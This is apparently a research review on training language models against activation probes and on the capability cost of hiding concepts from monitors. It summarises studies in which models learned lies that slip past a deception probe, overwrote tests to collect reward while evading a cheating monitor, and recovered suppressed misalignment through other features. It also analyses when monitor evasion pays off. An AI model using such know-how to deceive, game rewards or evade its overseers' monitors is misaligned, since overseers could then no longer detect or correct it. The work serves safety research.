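Whether a model learns to hide from the probe during training depends on how much reward it would lose by hiding and how hard it is to find a way to hide by trial and error. Lost ability affects training only where the reward depends on it, so a run that trained only on code wouldn't penalise a model for forgetting chemistry. If the model ends up honest, that therefore doesn't show that hiding would have made it less capable, because it may never have produced a response that escaped the probe.

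It also matters whose activations the probe reads. In some methods, a frozen copy of the original model reads the trained model's text, and the probe scores the copy's activations. The trained model can then raise its reward only by changing what it writes. In other methods, the probe reads the trained model's own activations, so the model can also raise its reward by changing them. Only this second kind of training directly pressures a model to hide in the way that would defeat an activation monitor, but most of the evidence comes from the first kind.

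### What decided between honesty and evasion

Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 conversations in which the context always contains the correct answer. Each conversation comes with a truthful reply and a deceptive one that the context directly contradicts. In one conversation, an app's internal log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

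Cundy and Gleave trained a linear probe on 5% of the data, using activations from the middle layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and used it to help label the rest. A truthful reply scored 1 point, a lie that the probe caught scored −1, and a lie that it missed scored 2. These scores represent raters who prefer a lie to the truth when they don't notice the lie. They used the scores to simulate choices between the truthful reply and the lie, then trained the model on those choices.

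The most profitable strategy under this scheme is to lie without getting caught. But a model that couldn't tell which lies the probe would catch should have stayed honest at fairly low recall. If the probe catches a share *r* of lies, the average lie earns

2(1 − *r*) − *r* = 2 − 3*r*

A lie earns more on average than the 1 point for the truth only if recall, *r*, is below one third. At 80% recall, the average lie earns −0.4 points.

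With one training algorithm, the models became mostly deceptive when the probe's recall was about 70% or lower. At 70% recall, an average lie would earn a reward of −0.1, so lying could be worthwhile only if the models told lies that the probe caught less often than usual. They did, and almost all of their replies scored below the threshold used in training. The original Llama model lied in 22% of its replies. Training with a 57% recall probe raised that to 93%, while training with a 95% recall probe lowered it to 8%.

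These runs used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several replies to each question, a second model scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The trained model can try many kinds of lie and repeat those that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of replies already in the dataset, so the model never tries out its own. With DPO, models lied in fewer than 25% of replies when the probe's recall was realistic, and in 15% when it was 82%. Cundy and Gleave think DPO gave the model too little feedback to learn which lies would get past the probe. This fits the argument from relative difficulty, since concealment was worth the same number of points under both algorithms but was harder to find under DPO.

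Another factor was the penalty for drifting away from the original model. GRPO maximises

reward − β · KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It averages the logarithm of how much more probable a reply is under the trained model than under the original one. The weight β sets how much the drift costs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training could lead a model to always give a strange kind of reply that the original model gave once in a million times. The divergence would be about ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. If the strange reply is an undetected lie that earns 1 point more than the truth, a weight of 0.2 on the divergence gives a penalty of 2.8 points, which outweighs the gain. Lowering the weight to 0.02 reduces the penalty to 0.28 points, so the lie pays off. If the original told the truth 80% of the time, always telling the truth gives a divergence of only 0.22, or a penalty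 of 0.04 points at the higher weight.

In the experiment, the drift penalty mattered most when the probe was mediocre. With about 70% recall (at a 0.1% false-positive rate), a strong penalty pushed the share of lies towards zero, while a weak one left about 90% of replies as undetected lies. With about 90% recall (at a 1% false-positive rate), the penalty's strength mattered much less. The penalty helped because the starting model was mostly honest. If that model had usually lied, the same penalty would have discouraged honesty.

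As the drift penalty got weaker, the replies also got worse. In the extreme case, they all followed one template, a vague opening with a few words from the context filled in. This is the closest the study comes to showing a loss of performance, but it isn't clear that hiding caused it. Drift penalties are often used to stop models from collapsing into repetitive text, whatever the training objective. Testing whether hiding played a part would require a control with the same weak penalty and no lie detector. At the standard penalty strength, replies were much more varied and fluent, and the models still lied when the probe was weaker, so evasion doesn't seem to require poor writing.

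The lies were also easier to detect than the detection rates suggest. Many that scored below the threshold still scored well above truthful replies, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms. Training had lowered the scores only as far as the reward required. The scores came from the original model's activations as it read the replies, so the main results concern lies that evade a probe on those activations, rather than lies that a trained model hides in its own activations.

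Cundy and Gleave measured honesty and detection, but not capability. They point out that DolusChat has no measure of how good a reply is or whether it solves the user's problem. The study shows which conditions favour evasion, but not how much capability the model loses, either on the concealed task or in general.

### Toxicity and the refitted probe

Wehner and Fritz measured a narrow capability. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without safety training, reply to toxic comments from an online forum. They used linear probes on the model's layer 20 activations to predict whether a separate text classifier would label the reply toxic.

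In preference training (with DPO), the original model wrote five replies to each comment, and a toxicity probe scored them. The least toxic reply became the good example and the most toxic became the bad one. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to predict the toxic comments, with a penalty whenever the probe detected toxicity in its activations. The purpose was to let a model learn from unfiltered text without becoming more toxic.

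The control in the preference-training experiment was a model trained on pairs chosen by the text classifier, and the control in the fine-tuning experiment was a model trained without the penalty. The held-out probes in the table were frozen and not used in training.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
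| Preference, text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 | 37.2 |
| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 | 37.0 |
| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 | 36.9 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 | 34.2 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 | 33.9 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 | 34.0 |

Preference training with a probe reduced toxic replies from 23% to 14 or 15%, and the probes still worked afterwards. Even the probe used to choose the training pairs still had an AUROC of 0.977. Surprisingly, probes did worst on the model trained without them. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to prefer replies that score well on a probe encourages it to keep the features the probe relies on.

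Part of this has a simpler explanation. The probe scored replies that the original model had written, using the original model's activations. Training therefore didn't reward the new model for changing its own activations, and there was little reason to expect the probes to fail. This doesn't explain why the control did so badly. Its probes lost accuracy even though its training didn't reward hiding from them, so a weaker probe isn't by itself a sign of concealment. Refitting the control's probes didn't help either, possibly because a model that writes few toxic replies gives a new probe few examples to learn from.

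In the fine-tuning experiment, the penalty applied to the trained model's own activations, and the results look a little more like evasion. The probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.942 on the penalised model and 0.974 on the control. A refitted probe reached 0.973 on the penalised model, so toxicity was about as easy to detect as in the control, but along a slightly different direction. Wehner and Fritz think that the penalty mostly lowered all the scores without changing their order. A monitor with a fixed threshold could therefore have missed more toxic replies than one would expect from the AUROCs, though lowering the threshold would correct much of this.

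The penalty also did little to reduce toxic replies. Fine-tuning raised their share from 22% to 38%, and the penalty brought it down to 35%. In a separate test with ten probes, penalties up to a thousand times heavier gave shares from 32% to 42%, depending on how the probes were combined. The task conflicted with the penalty here, because the model had to predict toxic comments well while its activations showed no toxicity. Preference training didn't require the model to be toxic, so it could improve with little loss in task performance.

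Wehner and Fritz measured capability by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On Wikipedia text, the models trained with probes did as well as their controls or very slightly better, so they showed no visible general loss. The fine-tuning experiment also roughly measures the loss on a concealed task, since the model was hiding traces of toxicity while it predicted toxic comments. On those comments, perplexity was 33.3 for the control, 33.4 with one probe and 33.6 with ten, an increase of at most 1%.

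These comparisons are properly matched, which is rare in this literature. But the models hid very little, so the figures show only that a small amount of hiding caused almost no loss in performance. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a model has become worse at answering questions or writing code. The researchers ran each experiment once and counted toxic replies to only 100 comments. A difference between 11 and 15 toxic replies could easily be chance, and even the fall from 23 to 14 just misses the usual threshold for significance if the two sets of replies are treated as independent. The experiments need repeating before anyone relies on the researchers' conclusion that preference training is safer for probes.

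### More factual answers and the general benchmarks

Prasad and colleagues tested a wider range of abilities. They trained Gemma-3-12B, an instruction-tuned Google model, to handle false claims in its own long answers about subjects such as biology, law and history. One pair of probes finds factual claims in an answer and flags those that are probably false. The model then maintains, retracts or corrects each flagged claim, and another pair of probes scores the retractions and corrections. The reward is that score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.

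The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounts for 35 of the 58 points. The corrections themselves account for another 13. The remaining 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims without any help, and only these show how training changed its ordinary behaviour.

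The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so this improvement didn't come from saying less. When Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers for completeness, clarity, specificity and accuracy, it chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

On ten general benchmarks, the average change was close to zero. The largest change was on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, where the score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Scores rose by 1 point on GPQA, the science test, and by 0.7 on GSM8K, and no other score moved by more than 0.4. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a 2-point fall is probably not chance. But the probes may not have caused it, because the comparison is with the original model rather than one given the same training with a different reward.

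The maths results can't rule out a larger loss. In these tests the original model scored 23.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with a published score of 83.8%. A test set-up that captures so little of the model's ability may also miss damage to that ability, especially to long chains of reasoning.

The reward probes still worked after training. When Prasad and colleagues used them to choose the best of 32 corrections, the share of successful corrections was essentially the same whether the probes ran on the original model's activations or the trained model's. The probes that flag false claims also worked on the trained model. They caught 56% of false claims, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false. But training never used their scores as a reward, so this is weaker evidence that probes still work after being used in training.

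Prasad and colleagues conclude that in this case the model found it easier to learn the intended behaviour than to evade the probe, though they add that more training might change this. The design helped make evasion difficult, because the probe read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model and the legibility and relevance ratings penalised strange text. The result shows that learning to be more factual didn't break the probe by accident, but because of this design it doesn't show that a probe would keep working if a model could earn reward by changing its own activations.

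Gemini judged the final answers, so the drop in false claims doesn't depend on the probes' scores. But Gemini had also labelled the probes' training data, so any consistent error it made could appear in both the labels and the judgments. Goodfire proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) does something similar on a smaller scale. It uses a linear probe in training to detect whether a model relied on a hint, and also reports a behavioural measure to check that the gains aren't an artefact of the probe.

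### When the task suffers

Wong and colleagues report a case in which training with a probe made a model worse at its task. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on medium and hard programming problems. The environment had a loophole that let the model overwrite the tests and collect the reward without solving the problem. They used a probe to detect this kind of cheating and reduced the model's reward whenever the probe fired. They repeated each experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time.

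Most runs with the probe penalty still ended in cheating, and the models had learned to evade the monitor. Wong and colleagues then closed the loophole and tested how many problems the models could solve. The penalised models did slightly worse than the model before training. Models trained without the loophole did far better, so the penalised models had missed nearly all the benefit of the training.

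A monitor with random errors did at least as well as the real probe, even when it was less accurate. Wong and colleagues simulated this monitor by flipping some of the true labels at random, which leaves no pattern for a model to exploit. When the monitor was right 90% of the time, cheating earned about 0.8 points on average, an honest attempt earned about 1.25, and the models learned to solve more problems. As in the lie-detector study, the monitor's error rate mattered less than whether the model could learn to predict the errors.

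The poor coding scores don't measure the capability lost to hiding. A model that cheats gets no practice at solving problems, whether or not it hides the cheating. The probe also flags some correct solutions by mistake, and penalizing them can discourage good code. Comparing these models with the unmonitored ones, which cheated freely and had no reason to hide it, would isolate the effect of hiding. If both solve equally few problems with the loophole closed, cheating explains the whole loss.

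## Whether task difficulty, model size and further training change the cost

Evading monitors lowered performance on SQL coding but hardly changed scores on general benchmarks. This may be because SQL coding is harder. If models lose more capability on harder tasks, activation monitors would limit complex sabotage much more than simple lies.

### The argument from difficulty

The argument is that a hard task needs more information about the hidden concept than an easy one, and that the model has to carry this information through more layers. The model can therefore hide less of it without doing the task worse.

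For example, a model that puts a wrong number in a report needs little more than the right number and the decision to change it. But if it sabotages a software project by planting a flaw that spans several files, it has to keep track of where the flaw is, which tests might reveal it and what it has already told the user. Most of this information is about the deception itself, and the model needs it at nearly every step.

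But a task can be hard without depending on the hidden concept. A model could hide all its information about deception and still solve a competition maths problem, which requires none of it. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) separates difficulty from dependence on particular features in ClinicalBERT, a small language model for medical text. Blocking features related to mortality during fine-tuning made the model's predictions worse, while blocking the same number of features related to artefacts in the data improved them. The task was equally hard both times, so the difference came from which features it needed. Difficulty should therefore affect how much capability a model loses only when it comes from the concealed behaviour.

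The claim about layers depends on where the monitor is. Suppose a model has 32 layers and the monitor reads the output of layer 20. If the model needs the concept for only ten layers in a row, it can do all of that work after layer 20, where the monitor can't detect it. If it needs 25 layers in a row, it has to start before layer 20 and finish after it, passing an intermediate result through the monitored layer. A model that reasons in writing can split the computation into shorter pieces, because each new token starts again at the first layer. But it has to write down the intermediate results, and a monitor that reads the text might detect them.

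The main objection is that large models hold redundant information. In BERT, a probe could still read part of speech after researchers deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions. A model with that much redundancy might lose a lot of information about a concept and still perform just as well.

I think this objection is right about frozen probes but much weaker for refitted ones. Suppose a model stores the same fact in ten places and clears the one that a frozen probe reads. The model loses almost nothing, but a refitted probe can read the other nine. To hide the fact from the refitted probe, the model has to clear or disguise all ten, which leaves it no spare copy to work from. Spare capacity would help it more, meaning room to store the fact in a form that its later layers can decode and the probe can't. Hard tasks may use up some of that room, but redundancy alone doesn't show how much of it a model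 has.

### Losses that the scores hide or exaggerate

Hard tasks could show a larger loss even if concealment did the same damage to every task. Suppose concealment halves the odds of success on every question. On an easy test where the control scores 98%, the odds fall from 49:1 to 24.5:1, and the concealing model scores 96%. On a harder test where the control scores 50%, the concealing model scores 33%. The loss in percentage points is about eight times larger on the harder test only because scores on the easy test are close to 100%.

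Long tasks can also magnify a small loss in capability. In the invented example below, a task succeeds only if every step does. The control gets each step right 99% of the time, and the concealing model 98%.

| Steps in the task | Control succeeds | Concealing model succeeds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 1 point |
| 10 | 90.4% | 81.7% | 8.7 points |
| 100 | 36.6% | 13.3% | 23.3 points |
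| 500 | 0.7% | less than 0.01% | 0.7 points |

This is a reason to expect larger losses on long tasks, regardless of how much information about the concept each step needs. It applies less to a model that checks its work, since a mistake it can correct doesn't have to make the task fail. At 500 steps the measured difference almost disappears again, because the control nearly always fails too.

A fair test of whether difficulty affects the loss in capability would use several versions of one task that differ in difficulty but depend equally on the concept. It would report the change in the odds of success as well as the change in the score. The SQL result covers only one task, so it can't show whether difficulty matters.

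### Larger models after a sudden edit

The part-of-speech experiments in *LEACE* covered seven models of different sizes. The table gives the bits each model needed per byte of text, where lower is better. Pythia is a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI.

| Model | Unedited | Part of speech removed | Increase | Guessing from word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 1.73 | 1.04 | 2.90 |
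| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 1.84 | 1.18 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 1.96 | 1.34 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 2.79 | 1.89 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 2.25 | 1.55 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 3.57 | 2.93 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 3.20 | 2.58 | 2.66 |

In the LLaMA family the loss grows steadily with model size. The Pythia results are less regular, but the two larger models lost more than the two smaller ones. Almost none of this loss comes from removing directions in general, because removing random ones added only 0.09 bits for the smallest Pythia model and 0.02 or less for the others.

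Larger models can also lose more because they predict text better to begin with, but this explains only a small part of the pattern in LLaMA. The 30B model's increase was 0.30 bits larger than the 7B model's, and its better starting point accounts for 0.07 bits of that difference. The other 0.23 bits come from the edited 30B model predicting text worse than the edited 7B model.

The larger models were also edited more times, because the method removes part-of-speech information at every layer and the three LLaMA models have 32, 40 and 60 layers. The increase per layer falls from about 0.033 bits in the smallest model to 0.022 in the largest. The damage may not add up evenly over layers, so this doesn't show that larger models are less affected by each edit. The comparison can't separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of the number of edits.

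Three of the edited Pythia models did worse than guessing from word frequencies while ignoring context. The edit must have led the later layers to make confident wrong predictions, because a model that only lacked information about the context could still learn how common each word is. If Pythia 6.9B could adapt, it could at least use word frequencies, so its loss would be at most about 2.0 bits instead of 2.93.

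### Larger models with new classifiers

Akbari and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they removed gender from four language models' representations of the biographies. GPT-2's trade-off closely matched BERT's, but the trade-off was clearly milder for Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek 7B. When the method could use the profession labels, DeepSeek lost only a little accuracy by the time gender was hidden.

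The difference between the two studies probably comes mostly from adaptation. The part-of-speech experiments left the rest of each network unchanged, while Akbari and colleagues trained new classifiers on the reshaped activations, so nothing depended on the old arrangement. A large model could be easier than a small one to break with a sudden edit and still be better at working without a concept once it has adapted.

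The tasks also differed. Predicting words depends on part of speech far more than predicting a profession depends on gender. Akbari and colleagues didn't test whether a model could still write well.

A model that learns to hide through training can adapt, so in that respect the milder result is closer to concealment. It is weak evidence about size, though. Without profession labels, DeepSeek's improvement over BERT was similar to Llama's, although it has more than five times as many parameters. The better results may come from something else the two newer models share:

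- **Width.** BERT and GPT-2 produce activations with 768 components, Llama 2,048 and DeepSeek 4,096. A wider activation gives the method more room to separate gender from profession.
- **Family and training.** The two newer models come from different developers, learned from much more text, and had extra training to follow instructions or hold conversations.
- **Settings.** In each round, the method keeps those functions of the activations that score above a cut-off. Akbari and colleagues set this cut-off ten times lower for Llama and DeepSeek than for BERT, which lets more information through.

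Akbari and colleagues think more capable models separate concepts more cleanly, so removing one disturbs the others less. This could well be true, but testing it would require models from one family that differ only in size, all tested with the same settings. The largest model in either study has 30 billion parameters and dates from 2023, and neither study tested a frontier model.

### Performance that comes back with training

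How much a model can recover through training matters for any measurement made soon after an edit. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) measured recovery in small models that label names in text. They ranked the neurons in each model by how strongly they responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model.

In DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter version of BERT, the F1 score on all types of name fell from 0.937 to 0.034. It recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and to 0.928 after eight. The remaining gap of 0.009 is about as large as the variation across the three runs.

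The model regained the concept along with its performance, so this isn't evidence that a model can lose a concept and keep its performance. Nothing in the retraining discouraged the model from representing place names, and Lo and colleagues found that it had moved them to earlier layers. Some of the neurons that came to represent place names had originally responded to similar concepts. A frozen probe on a later layer might have missed the change, but a refitted probe on an earlier layer would probably have found place names again.

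Recovery after random damage is a useful comparison. Lo and colleagues removed the same number of neurons at random from DistilGPT2, another small model. Its F1 score fell from 0.443 to 0.219, then rose to 0.453 after eight passes. The score ended slightly higher than it started, perhaps because the original model hadn't finished learning the task, so a fairer control would be an undamaged model given the same eight passes.

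### Training around a suppressed direction

Hiding is harder than recovering from damage, because the model has to do well while the concept is kept out of its activations. Casademunt and colleagues tested a version of this in 2025 as a way to control what models learn from fine-tuning. In their method, concept ablation fine-tuning, a developer chooses directions for unwanted concepts and removes them from the activations during fine-tuning, so the training can't use those directions.

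Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested a related penalty method meant to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to behave badly in one narrow area starts to behave badly in many others. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B to give bad financial advice, the share of misaligned answers on unrelated prompts rose from 0% to 40%.

To find the features responsible, they compared the original model's SAE features with those of the misaligned one. They kept 20 features at layer 20 that could both cause misalignment in the original model when strengthened and reduce it in the misaligned model when pushed the other way. They then repeated the fine-tuning with an added penalty. For a feature that increases with misalignment, the penalty at each token is

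max(0, *z* − *z*₀)²

where *z* is the feature's strength in the model being trained and *z*₀ its strength in a frozen copy of the original. A feature that rises from 2 to 5 adds 9 to the penalty, while one that falls from 2 to 1 adds nothing. For features that decrease with misalignment, the penalty works in the opposite direction.

A strong penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%, averaged over six kinds of bad advice and insecure code. The penalised models still performed their narrow training task, but 4.14% less often, in relative terms, than models trained without the penalty. For example, if an unpenalised model gave bad advice on 80% of prompts, the penalised model would do so on about 77%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points.

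This comparison has a matched control, since both sets of models received the same training apart from the penalty. But the 4.14% figure is imprecise. The evaluators used 30 to 100 prompts for each narrow task, and one variant of the method raised performance by 40% instead of lowering it. It seems safest to conclude that the loss was small.

With longer training, misaligned answers to unrelated prompts gradually returned, even when the penalty was strong. To test whether the layers after the blocked one had learned to restore the behaviour, Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all of those layers, but the misalignment still came back. It disappeared when they replaced the trained model's activations at layer 20 with the original model's as each token was generated. The information was therefore already present at layer 20, in a form that the penalty on the 20 features didn't cover.

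Another search of the retrained model found new features at the same layer that could control misalignment. Penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment lower throughout longer training. This is what one would expect if the model had redundant features for misalignment. A monitor that read only the original 20 features could miss misalignment that shows up in the new ones.

Training length can change a result substantially. A short run may make the necessary loss of capability look larger than it is, because the model hasn't had time to adapt. It may also make a fixed set of features seem to capture the behaviour better than it does.

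### Preventative steering and task scores

Preventative steering suppresses a direction in a less obvious way. Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2025, along with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as "evil". To find the "evil" vector, a developer averages a model's activations when it is prompted to be evil and again when it is prompted to be helpful, then subtracts the second average from the first. The developer adds this vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

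Adding an evil vector to a model's activations during training can prevent the model from becoming evil because it removes the need for the weights to change. Suppose the model can match some harmful training examples only if its activations move 3 units in the evil direction. Ordinary training changes the weights until they produce that shift. If the developer adds the 3 units during training, the weights don't need to change, and the activations move back when the developer removes the vector.

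Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested the method independently. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. Averaged over the four datasets, steering reduced misaligned answers to general questions from about 19% to less than 1%. They also trained models on harmless tasks, to check whether steering interfered with ordinary learning:

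| Harmless task | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about Faroese texts | 0% | 41.6% | 48.8% |
| Algebra with the usual operators | 40.8% | 37.0% | 36.8% |
| Algebra with swapped operators, version 1 | 0% | 30.0% | 34.9% |
| Algebra with swapped operators, version 2 | 1% | 34.3% | 31.8% |
| Algebra with swapped operators, version 3 | 0% | 37.7% | 39.2% |
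| GSM8K by reinforcement learning, weak steering | 66.3% | 90.7% | 66.0% |
| GSM8K by reinforcement learning, strong steering | 66.3% | 90.7% | 38.3% |

In the first five rows, the models learned from worked examples, and steering made little difference or helped. The gain on Faroese held up when Kaczér and colleagues repeated the experiment with other random seeds. The algebra results come from single runs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

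The algebra tasks are a weak test of whether difficulty increases the loss in capability. Steering did no more harm on the swapped versions, which change what symbols such as + and × mean, than on ordinary algebra. The untrained model almost always fails the swapped versions, but after ordinary training it did about as well on them as on the usual ones. The versions therefore differ mostly in how much the model has to change, not in how hard they are after training. None of them requires the model to use an "evil" direction either, so the argument from difficulty predicts no extra loss here.

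How much the model has to change did matter for another method, a penalty on drift from the original model's output probabilities. When Kaczér and colleagues tried it, the model scored 0 or 1% on all three swapped versions. The penalty held back every kind of change, including those the task required.

The maths results are much worse. Reinforcement learning can reward correct answers only if the model produces them, and with the evil vector added, the reward collapsed during training. Weak steering left a 3-billion-parameter model at its starting score, so it missed the whole 24-point gain, and strong steering left it well below its starting score. The scores are averages over three runs on 100 test questions, and the steered runs varied a lot. The loss seems to come from disrupted learning, because school maths doesn't depend on the evil direction.

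Kaczér and colleagues also measured how often the models gave the harmful answers they had been trained to give, a task that does depend on the suppressed direction. Steering reduced the average share of such answers from 36% to 23% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 44% to 13% in a 32-billion-parameter model. The drop was small for insecure code in the 7-billion model (51.6% to 51.3%) and large for legal advice (22.7% to 3.9%).

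These figures support the idea that the loss depends on how much a task uses the suppressed concept. They also provide a second case in which the larger model lost more, this time with training. But Kaczér and colleagues used the same steering strength for both models, and that strength may affect one more than the other. They ran each experiment once, with 30 questions per dataset.

### Stopping a behaviour or hiding it

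Concept ablation fine-tuning, feature penalties and preventative steering all aim to stop a model from behaving badly. A steered model that no longer gives malicious answers has nothing to conceal and doesn't need information about malice. Its good score on Faroese questions shows that it can do without the evil direction on a task that never used it. A concealing model still misbehaves, so it needs whatever information the misbehaviour requires.

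A result that is good for the developer can therefore be a failure for a model trying to avoid detection, and the reverse. If a steered model gives less harmful legal advice, the developer may count that as a success, but a model trying to give such advice undetected would have become worse at its concealed task. When misalignment came back after long training, the penalty had failed as a safety method, but the result showed that the model could continue a behaviour without the features that first produced it.

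Of these experiments, the one on bad financial advice comes closest to testing concealment. The models continued to give the advice while the penalty suppressed 20 features linked to misalignment, and they lost only about 4% of their performance. This suggests that a model may lose little when it hides an easy behaviour from a small, fixed set of features. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose those features for their effect on unrelated prompts, so bad financial advice may never have depended on them much. They also did not test whether a refitted probe could detect the advice. Giving bad advice requires little planning, so the result provides almost no evidence about sabotage that takes many steps.
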